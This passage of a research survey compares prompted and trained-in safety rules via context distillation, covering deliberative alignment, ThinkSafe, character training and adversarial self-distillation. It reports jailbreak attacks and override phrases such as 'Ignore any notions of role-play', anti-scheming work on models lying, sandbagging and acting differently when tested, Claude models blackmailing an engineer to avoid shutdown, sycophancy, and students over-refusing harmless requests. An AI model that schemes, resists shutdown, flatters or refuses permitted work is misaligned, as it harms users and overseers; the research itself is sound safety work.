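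Meta used a reward model to check the teacher's answers when it trained its Llama 2 chat models. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) put a short safety prompt, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before adversarial requests, then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on its own answers. They also wrote prompts for particular categories of risk, with a template for a good answer. These prompts raised the answers' safety reward model scores more than the generic prompt did.

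The safety prompt sometimes made answers worse. It led to more false refusals on helpful requests, so the team used it only on adversarial ones. Even on those, if the original answer was already good, the prompted answer tended to be vaguer and full of generic concerns. The team therefore kept the prompted answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original.

This amounts to choosing the better of two answers, one written with the prompt and one without. A student trained this way can improve on the prompted teacher by avoiding cases in which the prompt does harm. But the check only compares the two answers, so an unsafe answer can pass if the original was worse. Llama 2 also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so we can't tell from the released model's safety how much this step contributed.

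### Deliberative alignment

In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the student learns the reasoning behind a refusal as well as the refusal. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes the method as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI stresses that deliberative alignment trains the model on reasoning that discusses the rules, whereas Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce training labels and never shows their text to the trained model.

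The developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data. They put the part of the safety specification that applies to a request, such as the rules on illicit behavior, in the system prompt. The model reasons about those rules and answers. A reward model with access to the specification then scores the results, and the developers discard the low-scoring ones. They remove the specification from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes this step as context distillation.

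The reward model that filtered the teacher's answers then scores the student's own replies during reinforcement learning. This second stage can train the student to give safer replies than any the prompted teacher wrote, because safer replies earn more reward whether or not the teacher would have produced them.

In one example, a user writes in a simple cipher to ask for an untraceable way to pay for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find them. Although its prompt contains no specification, OpenAI's o1 model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, identifies the attempt to trick it, and refuses.

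OpenAI reports that o1 both resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show whether o1 was safer than its starting model would have been with the specification in its prompt.

In the full paper by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, using safety data in only the supervised stage or only the reinforcement learning stage gave results between those of a model with no safety data and those of the full method. Imitation and reward both contributed, but the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the filter is part of the supervised stage.

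Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the method uses a model to judge its own outputs inside its training loop. If the initial setup is wrong, he argues, training will "crystalize and expand the mistakes you made." This is again the problem of a shared blind spot. Mowshowitz accepts that people check the results outside the loop, but he expects those checks to catch much the same problems as existing methods.

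Smaller models may also gain less from detailed rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* found that when open models reasoned from long, explicit rules, they consistently became less helpful but did not consistently become more harmless. Simple rules combined with example cases worked better.

### Training against scheming

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, used the same method in 2025 to train models against covert actions. These include lying, falsifying work, hiding rule violations and deliberately underperforming. The two organizations trained the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to follow a specification that prohibits these actions, again with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The training tasks were artificial situations in which rules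 conflicted.

Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training didn't fully remove hidden goals that researchers had trained into a model, and later training for other abilities undid some of the improvement.

The models often noted in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. A model took fewer covert actions when researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. Part of the reduction in covert actions may therefore come from the models recognizing tests better. The same problem applies when a judge filters training data. If a model misbehaves only when it believes nobody is checking, the replies it writes for a training set may contain nothing for the judge to remove.

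### ThinkSafe

ThinkSafe is the simplest of these systems and the easiest to analyze. Lee and colleagues prepend an instruction to each harmful request, telling a frozen copy of the model that the request is harmful and to refuse it. They add nothing to harmless requests. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, removes replies it classifies as unsafe, and the student trains on the remaining reasoning and answers.

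The table shows how many of the teacher's replies to harmful requests the classifier discarded, and the attack success rate on HarmBench before and after training.

| Model | Replies discarded | HarmBench before | HarmBench after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.84% | 68.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.29% | 52.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.35% | 38.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16% | 35.1% | 9.1% |
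| R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.86% | 67.3% | 53.0% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 2.93% | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 0.48% | 52.3% | 27.1% |

For Qwen3-8B, the filter removed about one reply in 600, which probably doesn't explain the fall from 35.1% to 9.1%. The filter removed the most replies for R1-Distill-1.5B, where training helped the least.

The results also don't suggest that the students became safer than their teachers. The classifier rejected about 5% of the prompted Qwen3-0.6B's replies to the training requests, while the student gave harmful answers to 40% of the HarmBench requests. The two sets of requests may differ in difficulty, and the results don't include a prompted teacher's score on HarmBench. Still, a gap this large suggests that the student didn't fully learn to imitate its teacher.

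Fu and colleagues' reproduction of ThinkSafe supports this reading. They trained the whole model, whereas Lee and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights. Their ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-0.6B answered 7.6% of HarmBench requests, down from 83.2%, although it refused 24% of the harmless requests in WildBenign. The test settings differed, but more thorough training on filtered replies seems to have mattered much more than the filter.

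Much of the benefit came from the reasoning that the student copied. The safety average combines three attack success rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. When the team removed the reasoning from the refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless requests, this average rose from 29.5 to 44.4 for R1-Distill-7B and from 19.1 to 33.7 for R1-Distill-8B. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, which became slightly safer without the reasoning.

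Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the refusal instruction. They sampled five replies to each request and kept the request only if the classifier accepted all five. Qwen3-8B's safety average got slightly worse, from 19.6 to 21.3, while ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5. But the all-five rule is an unusually poor filter. It keeps only 3% of the requests that the model handles safely half the time, so the data consists mostly of requests the model already handles well. Keeping any safe reply among the five would have preserved 97% of those half-safe requests. The experiment shows only that this filter fails, so filtering without a safety prompt might still work.

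Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training data and scored the harmful-request tests, which could make the students look safer than they are. To check this, the team filtered the data with WildGuard instead and kept Llama-Guard-3 for scoring. The safety average went from 4.5 to 5.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 29.7 to 29.8 for Qwen3-0.6B, so the students had not simply learned to satisfy one classifier. The two classifiers could still miss the same harmful answers, and since each removes little data, swapping them could hardly have changed much.

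### What students keep from their starting models

A clean training set doesn't guarantee a safe student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small chat models on filtered reasoning from seven reasoning models, making 42 teacher-student pairs. Their results show that training can still go wrong after filtering. But the teachers were separate models, not prompted copies of the students, so the study can't settle whether a student can become safer than its own prompted version.

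Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training requests, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. Weak teachers also reduced their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student lost 48% to 57% of its score on maths and knowledge tests when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students still gave harmful answers even though the judge had removed them from the training data. The researchers traced these failures to the models the students started from. The student's token probabilities were closer to its starting model's on harmful replies than on safe ones, and so were its internal activations at the last token of the reply.

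Many of the failures were partly random. When the researchers sampled eight replies per request, students replied safely more than half the time to a sizeable share of the requests they had failed on a single try. Best-of-N sampling could therefore help when the student answers users. The researchers tried this by generating eight replies and choosing the one whose activations differed most from the starting model's, without an outside judge.

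The table shows the average change in attack success relative to a single reply, for students that had finished supervised training. DAN is a collection of human-written jailbreaks, and StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests.

| How the reply was chosen | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| Highest confidence | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% |
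| Least like the starting model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% |

Choosing the reply in which the student was most confident made the student much less safe. This result is a reason to doubt that a model's preferred answer is its safest, which the argument for low temperature assumes.

Choosing the reply least like the starting model (best-of-N) still cut attack success by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning. However, after supervised training it lowered maths scores by 8% and knowledge scores by 11%, and it requires eight replies to every request. It made almost no difference against the adaptive attack PAIR. For a small Llama student, deliberative alignment cut PAIR's success rate from 88% to 68%, and best-of-N lowered it to 66%. For a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters, deliberative alignment cut the rate from 68% to 18%, and best-of-N left it at 18%.

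A prompted teacher could also choose among eight replies, so this gain doesn't show that training can make a student safer than its teacher.

### Judge or imitation?

Lee and colleagues' experiment on Qwen3-0.6B provides the best evidence on how much each part contributes. They compared ThinkSafe with two other methods. The first was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of replies and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It used the classifier's score as the reward and had no prompted teacher. The second was on-policy self-distillation, which had the prompted teacher but no classifier.

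| Training | Prompted teacher | Judge | Safety average | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | 48.2 | 0 |
| GRPO | No | As reward | 37.0 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | Yes | No | 28.9 | 37.2 |
| ThinkSafe | Yes | As filter | 29.7 | 3.1 |

Imitation without a judge improved the score by 19.3 points, and a judge without imitation improved it by 11.2. ThinkSafe, which uses both, improved it by 18.6. We can't tell from these numbers exactly how much each part contributed, because the methods also differ in who writes the training text and the results come from one small model. But the judge was clearly not necessary for most of ThinkSafe's gain. The filter may have helped mainly by making off-policy training nearly as good as slower on-policy training, and even that could be due to the data instead.

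Reward seems to matter more in the larger systems. Both Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment improved when reinforcement learning followed imitation. For Llama 2, the reward model mainly limited the damage that the safety prompt did to good answers. In the anti-scheming work, the models went through both supervised and reinforcement learning, so the overall drop in covert actions doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

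A direct test of the filter would train two students on replies from the same prompted teacher, one on all the replies and the other on only those left after the unsafe ones are removed. A judge that wasn't used for the filtering would then score both students and the teacher.

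## Is a trained-in rule harder to talk a model out of than a prompted one?

Training a rule into a model's weights prevents some ways of bypassing it, because the rule no longer has to be in the prompt, where a user could tell the model to ignore it or a developer could forget to include it. But training doesn't necessarily make the model better at recognising disguised requests, and direct comparisons have had mixed results. A trained-in character held up better than a prompted one when the model was told to drop it, but a safety guideline balanced safety and helpfulness better in the prompt than after training.

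### How a prompted rule fails

A language model receives its system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one sequence of tokens. Nothing in its code makes the prompt's rules binding, and it gives them priority only as far as training has taught it to. Someone planning a burglary can try to talk it out of the rules by writing that they were for a test and no longer apply, or by chatting about sash windows for an hour before asking how to force one. If a developer leaves the rules out to save money, the model goes back to agreeing to such requests.

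In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) show that models can break prompted rules even when nobody tries to talk them out of it. They added between one and twenty if-then rules to the prompt of a real text-adventure game. Each rule required the model to output a particular text under a particular condition. Scripted user messages triggered the rules, and a program checked the replies. The five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini, handled a few rules, but their pass rates fell towards zero as the number of rules grew. The real system prompts the team collected contained about five rules on average.

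*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) extends the measurement to 10 to 160 rules, again with five models. Each model wrote a short essay under rules such as a fixed first word or a ban on exclamation marks. Adherence had fallen to its lowest level by 80 rules.

Safety policies are probably less exposed than these results suggest. If a model follows each of twenty rules 95% of the time, independently, it will pass a test that requires all twenty only 36% of the time. But a request for help with a burglary usually involves just one or two clauses of a safety policy.

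Earlier conversation also weakens a prompted rule. Mu and colleagues filled the context with examples of unrelated tasks, such as translation, and checked whether the model still followed its prompt. It generally did so less reliably when the examples were spread over several turns than when they were all in one message, and its reliability fell further as the number of turns grew.

Developers can train a model to follow system prompts more reliably. One team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on realistic system prompts, and then on pairs of replies in which one followed the prompt better than the other. The resulting model followed system prompts better than GPT-4o-mini on every benchmark they compared. On the easiest tasks in AgentDojo, where an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent reads, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to zero. Any comparison between prompted and trained-in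 rules therefore depends on how well the model already follows prompts, and a model that follows them badly will make training look better.

### Trained-in refusals also give way

Users can often talk models out of rules learned in ordinary safety training, so training a rule into the weights doesn't guarantee that it will hold. A trained-in rule might still hold up better over a conversation than a prompted one, since later text can't push it further back in the context.

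*TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 medical conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies and 63.0% of second replies. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. This happened in 24.4% of Grok 4.3's conversations, the lowest rate, and in 96.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of these failures came at the first follow-up message, when the user asked again, so a long context can't be the main explanation.

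A model's replies can become less safe as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), 46% of GPT-OSS-20B's replies to one line of questioning were safe at the eleventh turn, but only 28% were safe much later. After about the thirtieth turn, the simulated user's messages were often harmless, yet the model's replies remained less safe than those messages. This suggests that earlier text was still influencing the model, although the paper cautions that accumulated context may not be the only cause.

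The two studies show that training a rule into a model doesn't guarantee the model will keep following it. Neither tested the same rule in a prompt, so they don't show which kind of rule a model stops following sooner.

### Telling a model to drop its character

The clearest comparison between prompting and training is about personality. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three small open models to adopt each of eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

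For each character, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements. One from the humorous constitution reads "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of requests in character with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered the same requests without the constitution.

The team then trained the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies. If $y^+$ is the teacher's reply, $y^-$ the student's original reply, $p_0$ the starting model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, the basic loss is

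$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ was 0.1. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write the teacher's reply and less likely to write its own old one.

This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens, whereas a KL divergence reaches its minimum when the student matches the teacher. The student can therefore end up more in character than the teacher. The team limited this by adding one term that penalises large changes to the student's probabilities and another that rewards the student for giving the teacher's replies a high probability.

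In the final stage, the team fine-tuned the student on text it had generated itself. This text included 10,000 reflections on its character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it generated both sides. Only this stage resembles self-distillation, because the teacher in the previous stage was a different model.

To test how firmly models kept each character, the researchers added instructions such as "Ignore any notions of role-play" to 500 requests. A separate classifier tried to identify the character from the reply. Models given the character only in the system prompt often reverted to the style of a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it writes, kept the character much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. On average across the three models, training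 kept the character most reliably, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

Another test inserted an out-of-character reply from the original model into the conversation, then prompted the trained model with "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with how accurately it recognises the intended characters. It also shows how often a judge found the fully trained model's replies more coherent than each alternative's.

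| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| F1, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than distillation alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The self-written data improved the students a good deal without help from a stronger teacher. But the students also trained more, so reflection may not explain all of the gain.

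However, the instruction to drop the role is a harder test for a prompted model than for a trained one. It tells the model to answer in a way that is true to its "real identity". A prompted model has to abandon its system prompt to do that, while a trained model can reasonably stay in character because the character has become its default. The test shows that training changed the default, which matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the trained model would resist a user who argued against a particular rule. The averages also include the saboteur, so the same method could make a harmful character harder to remove.

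### The same guideline in the prompt and in the weights

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of safety, in which the teacher and student start from the same model. Qwen3 models wrote their own safety guidelines from a small set of harmful and harmless examples. Each model tried out its guideline, rewrote it four times based on its mistakes, and kept the version it scored highest.

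The wording of the guideline made a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter model's guideline required it to refuse certain requests "even in a fictional context". The 4-billion-parameter model's guideline treated a clearly fictional setting as a reason to answer, so the rule itself allowed mistakes such as answering any burglary question set in a novel. When the smaller model used the larger one's guideline, its combined score for safety and helpfulness on WildJailbreak rose from 77.6% to 92.8%.

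To train the guideline into each model, the team collected replies the model wrote with the guideline in its prompt. They kept only refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, then fine-tuned the model on 200 examples of each, with the guideline removed from the prompt. They then ran a round of DPO, mostly on pairs of the fine-tuned model's own right and wrong replies.

The table gives results on WildJailbreak, which also includes harmless requests that resemble its harmful ones.

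| Model | Version | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No guideline | 51.4% | 3.3% |
| | Guideline in prompt | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| | After fine-tuning | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| | After fine-tuning and DPO | 12.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | No guideline | 47.6% | 3.8% |
| | Guideline in prompt | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| | After fine-tuning | 5.7% | 19.1% |
| | After fine-tuning and DPO | 5.7% | 18.1% |

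The 8B student was less safe than its prompted teacher and refused over four times as many harmless requests. The 14B student answered 1.9 points fewer harmful requests than its teacher, but this is weak evidence that it was safer, because human ratings of the students differed from the automatic scores by 6.9 points on average. It also refused five times as many harmless requests.

These results conflict with those in *PolicyAlign*, whose students beat their prompted teachers on both measures. It is unclear why, because the two methods differ in several ways, including who writes the training text. The over-refusal here can't have come from students copying refusals of harmless requests, because the team had removed those from the fine-tuning data. More likely, the students learned too crude a distinction between harmful and harmless requests from 400 examples.

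With more training data, the success rate of attacks on the 8B student fell to 1.9%, below the teacher's 4.3%, but the student's over-refusal rose sharply. A developer who measured only attack success would conclude that the student was safer than its teacher.

Training did carry over to a different kind of disguise. On MaliciousEducator, which presents harmful requests as teaching material, fine-tuning on WildJailbreak data cut the attack success rate against the 14B model from 97.8% to 13.3%. Putting a guideline written for this dataset in the model's prompt brought the rate to 11.1%.

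Wang and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks on the students, each using 100 harmful requests. One searches for a readable story or scenario to wrap around the request, and the other for instructions to append to it. Fine-tuning reduced attack success by about 24 to 26 percentage points in every case, but between 28% and 58% of the attacks still worked. On the 14B model, DPO undid most of the gain against the first attack, raising its success rate from 28% to 51%.

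The results can't show whether the trained-in version is harder to break, because the team did not attack the model with the guideline in its prompt. The attacks were also fairly weak, with only about twelve attempts per request. The wrapper search succeeded on 28% of its 100 requests, less than the 33% of HarmBench requests that the fine-tuned 14B model answered with no search. A persistent attacker would probably do better.

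### Would the teacher's jailbreaks work on the student?

A jailbreak that targets the prompt, for example by telling the model to disregard its instructions, should be much less effective against a student with no prompt. A jailbreak that hides the purpose of a request will probably work on both models. The student started from the same weights as the teacher, and if the teacher answered disguised requests during training, the student may have learned to answer them too.

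Attack success rates alone can't confirm this. In the table above, the 8B teacher failed on 4.3% of harmful requests and its fine-tuned student on 10.0%, but the student's failures might include all or none of the teacher's. Wang and colleagues developed their adaptive attacks separately for each model, so those results don't measure transfer either.

A useful test would be to try two groups of jailbreaks on the student, ones that worked on the teacher and ones that failed. If the first group worked much more often than the second, the two models would share weaknesses, and an attacker with access to either model could use it to prepare attacks on the other.

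### Do trained-in principles reach new situations?

A prompted rule is in the model's context whatever the user asks, but a trained-in rule may apply only in situations that resemble the training examples. A user could then get around the trained-in rule by changing the situation instead of arguing against it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this problem at Anthropic. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios where the models faced shutdown. The paper attributes this largely to safety training that consisted mostly of ordinary chats, whereas in the scenarios the model acted as an agent with tools.

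They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. A judge had removed every example in which the AI gave in, but the misalignment rate across three kinds of scenario fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then used context distillation, adding an instruction to the system prompt while generating the examples and removing it before training. The best instruction told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. With the same filter, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

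Both sets of examples showed only good behavior, so the difference must come from how the replies were written. Replies written with the instruction more often weighed the ethics of the choice, while those written without it might simply ignore the chance to misbehave. In this experiment, prompting the teacher added a larger gain than training on its filtered, unprompted replies had.

Training on scenarios very close to the test made Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmail anyone, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

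A dataset of conversations in which Claude helps a user think through an ethical dilemma generalized better than the artificial scenarios. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well on the blackmail-style tests as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios, and the resulting model did best overall on a broader alignment assessment. Most of the benefit depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution. The misalignment rate was about 1% with that step and 19% without it.

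Even so, trained-in behavior can depend on superficial details of the prompt. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Examples of good behavior can also fit more than one rule. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the documents. Context distillation may have the same ambiguity, since the student is trained on the teacher's responses without the safety prompt that shaped them.

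Anthropic's more recent experience suggests that the problem remains. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. But the best training methods in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

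### Does the rule survive further training?

Kutasov and colleagues further trained several versions of a small Claude model with reinforcement learning. The versions first trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage throughout. But the reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behavior, so it was unlikely to weaken the rule.

Further training for other purposes is a harder test. *Can Native Safety Travel?* showed that distillation from a safer model can slow the loss of safety during maths fine-tuning without preventing it. The anti-scheming training by OpenAI and Apollo Research also lost some of its effect when the models were later trained for other abilities.

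A prompted rule has an advantage here because a developer can use the same prompt after any amount of further training. But that training may have made the model worse at following the prompt, so the developer would have to retest the prompted model too.

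## What if the teacher sees a plainer or safer request than the student?

If the teacher sees an easier version of a request during training, the student can become much safer than the teacher would be on the harder version. The teacher answers the version it handles well, and the student learns to give that answer to the harder version, where the model would otherwise fail.

Suppose a model refuses 98% of plain requests for help with a burglary but only 10% of those framed as part of a novel. In ordinary context distillation, the teacher and student both see the fictional framing, so the student learns to answer as the teacher does. If the developer removes the framing from the teacher's copy of the request, the teacher usually refuses, and the student learns to refuse even when it sees the framing. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would refuse 98% of the framed requests. That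 is 88 points more than the teacher would refuse if it saw the framing, but no more than the teacher refuses when the requests are plain.

With $x$ for the plain request and $\tilde x$ for the disguised one, training reduces the divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde x,\,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_0(\cdot\mid x,\,y_{<t})\big)$$

at each position $t$ of a reply $y$. Low temperature and averaging can't remove a systematic error like the novel exception, but this method can, as long as the developer has a plain version of the request. That is easy when the developer added the disguise, and impossible for a disguise nobody has thought of. The method can also remove context that matters. A question about how a character gets past a lock may deserve an answer, and the plain version leaves out the reason.

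### Training against attacks

Akhondzadeh and colleagues built this idea into a method called Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), published in October 2026. It runs in rounds. At the start of each round, the team uses five automated attacks to try to make the current model comply with 100 harmful requests, in about 228,000 attempts. They keep up to 16 successful prompts for each combination of request and attack, and drop any request that the teacher answers harmfully even when it is worded plainly.

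The student then replies to the attacked requests. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round, receives the plain request instead and gives its next-token probabilities at each position of the student's reply. A judge rates each reply, and only harmful replies count towards the loss. The Qwen2.5-14B teacher had no safety prompt, but the Llama-3-8B teacher had an instruction saying that the request was harmful and that it must refuse. After each round, the trained student becomes the next teacher.

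This on-policy training can correct a student that has already started to comply. The teacher is given the request without the text that an attack added, so it may favour a return to refusing where the student would keep complying. The team replayed one harmful answer from an attacked model and found that the teacher's preferred continuations led back to a refusal.

A second loss, the benign anchor, limits how much the model changes on harmless requests. The teacher and student see the same harmless prompt, and the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities on the student's own reply.

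The team tested the models on 100 other harmful requests. They used GCG, PAIR, 1,000 random alterations of each request, and 1,024 prompts that a diffusion language model had written in advance, and they also sampled 1,000 replies to each plain request. A request counted as broken if any attempt succeeded. The table shows the rounds that the team tested in full and the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered.

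| Round | Qwen, requests broken | Qwen, safe prompts answered | Llama, requests broken | Llama, safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 84.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 70.0% | 93% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 22% | 25.6% | 34% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 14% | 31.2% | 23% | 56.8% |
| 7 | – | – | 8% | 44.0% |
| 9 | – | – | 14% | 43.2% |
| 10 | – | – | 16% | 44.4% |

The paper's main results are 14% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. The Llama figure is probably too low, because the team chose round 7 for having the lowest score on this same test. The team trained each model only once, so some of the difference between rounds 7 and 10 may also be due to chance.

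Training made Qwen refuse far more harmless requests. Its refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts built around a word with two meanings rose from 8% to 68%. When a user asked how to end a Python process, the trained model called the request inappropriate and then gave the commands. The trained models scored within about 1.5 points of the starting models on multiple-choice knowledge tests, so the problem did not show up in those scores.

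### What the anchor prevents

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also ran a single round on Llama with and without the anchor. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on the teacher's refusals of the plain requests.

| One round on Llama-3-8B | Requests broken | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 100% | 80.0% |
| ASD with anchor | 98% | 75.6% |
| ASD without anchor | 1% | 0.0% |
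| Fine-tuning with anchor | 51% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning without anchor | 4% | 1.2% |

Without the anchor, ASD produced a model that refused everything, so attacks almost never succeeded. Two more rounds of fine-tuning with the anchor had nearly the same result. Attacks succeeded on 2% of harmful requests, and the model answered 3.6% of safe prompts.

We can test whether ASD does more than make a model refuse by comparing it with a defence that over-refuses at a similar rate. Distributional adversarial training (DAT) trains a model on fixed refusals to a wide range of attacks. On Llama, the DAT model answered 42.4% of safe prompts, and attacks succeeded on 47% of harmful requests. ASD answered slightly more safe prompts and resisted attacks much better, even in its last round. On Qwen, attacks succeeded on 14% of harmful requests with ASD and 44% with DAT, but ASD answered only 31.2% of safe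 prompts, while DAT answered 50.0%.

Much of ASD's lead comes from the results on PAIR attacks. The team's version of PAIR succeeded against the DAT version of Qwen on 35% of requests, while DAT's developers reported 0% with their own version. The ASD students had also trained against PAIR, GCG and the other attack methods in the test, so they may do worse against a new kind of attack.

### Can this student beat its teacher on the plain request?

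On attacked requests, the student is clearly safer than the model it started from. It was even safer under attack than its first teacher, the starting Qwen model, was on plain requests. When the team sampled 1,000 replies to each plain request, the starting model gave at least one harmful answer for 29% of requests. After five rounds, this fell to 1%. All five kinds of attempt combined got a harmful answer from the student on only 14% of requests.

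A single round of perfect imitation couldn't achieve that, but ASD runs several rounds, and each round's teacher is the previous round's student, so an improvement in one round can raise the standard for the next. ASD also trains only on replies the judge finds harmful, so the student copies the teacher where the student has failed and isn't trained to repeat the teacher's lapses elsewhere. The student's general reluctance to answer must also explain part of the gain, since it answered far fewer safe prompts than its first teacher.

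The team also tested whether the models could recover after a harmful opening. It took 59 harmful answers that the starting Qwen model had written, gave each model the first few tokens, and sampled eight continuations. The ASD student recovered more often than its first-round teacher. This is consistent with the KL bound, which limits how far the two can differ but doesn't determine which is safer, and after the first round the student was imitating a newer teacher anyway. The openings also came from requests on which the starting model had already failed, so the test probably made that model look less safe than it usually is.

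Recovery was weaker on Llama. After eight tokens of a harmful answer, the ASD student explicitly refused in only 6% of continuations, compared with 16% for the DAT model. Both models complied in 9%. In the rest, the ASD student mostly changed the subject and the DAT model mostly produced broken text.

### Ignoring flattery and jailbreak wrappers

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same pairing of inputs in a simpler, off-policy procedure. The clean prompt contains only the request, and the wrapped prompt adds text that should not change the answer, such as a role-play or the user's opinion. The researchers fine-tune the model to respond to the wrapped prompt with the answer it gave to the clean one.

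They also tried matching the model's internal activations instead of its words. If $h_\theta$ is the activation at a given layer and token, and $h_0$ is the starting model's, the loss averages

$$\big\|h_\theta(p_{\text{wrapped}})-h_0(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2$$

over all layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. Training on every token position made the models unstable.

For sycophancy, the wrapped prompt was a multiple-choice question in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's suggestion on 67.8% of questions before training, 79.5% after training on outputs, and 80.1% after training on activations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2% and 86.7%, respectively. Accuracy on the unwrapped questions hardly fell, and it rose on some models.

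A side experiment on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, suggests how much safety a student can fail to learn. Without any training, the team copied the activations from the clean prompt into the model as it read the wrapped one. This simulates a student that matches its teacher perfectly while reading the prompt. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Activation training raised the rate only to 64%, about two fifths of the improvement from copying. Part of the gap may be because the training used only the prompts' shared ending, while the copying covered the whole prompt.

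For jailbreaks, the team kept only cases in which the model refused the clean request but answered the same request wrapped in a jailbreak. This filter left between 830 and 1,330 examples and guaranteed that the teacher was right on all of them. In the table, ClearHarm and WildguardTest are sets of harmful requests with jailbreaks, and the last column covers WildJailbreak's harmless look-alikes.

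| Model | Training | ClearHarm attack success | WildguardTest attack success | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| | Outputs | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| | Activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
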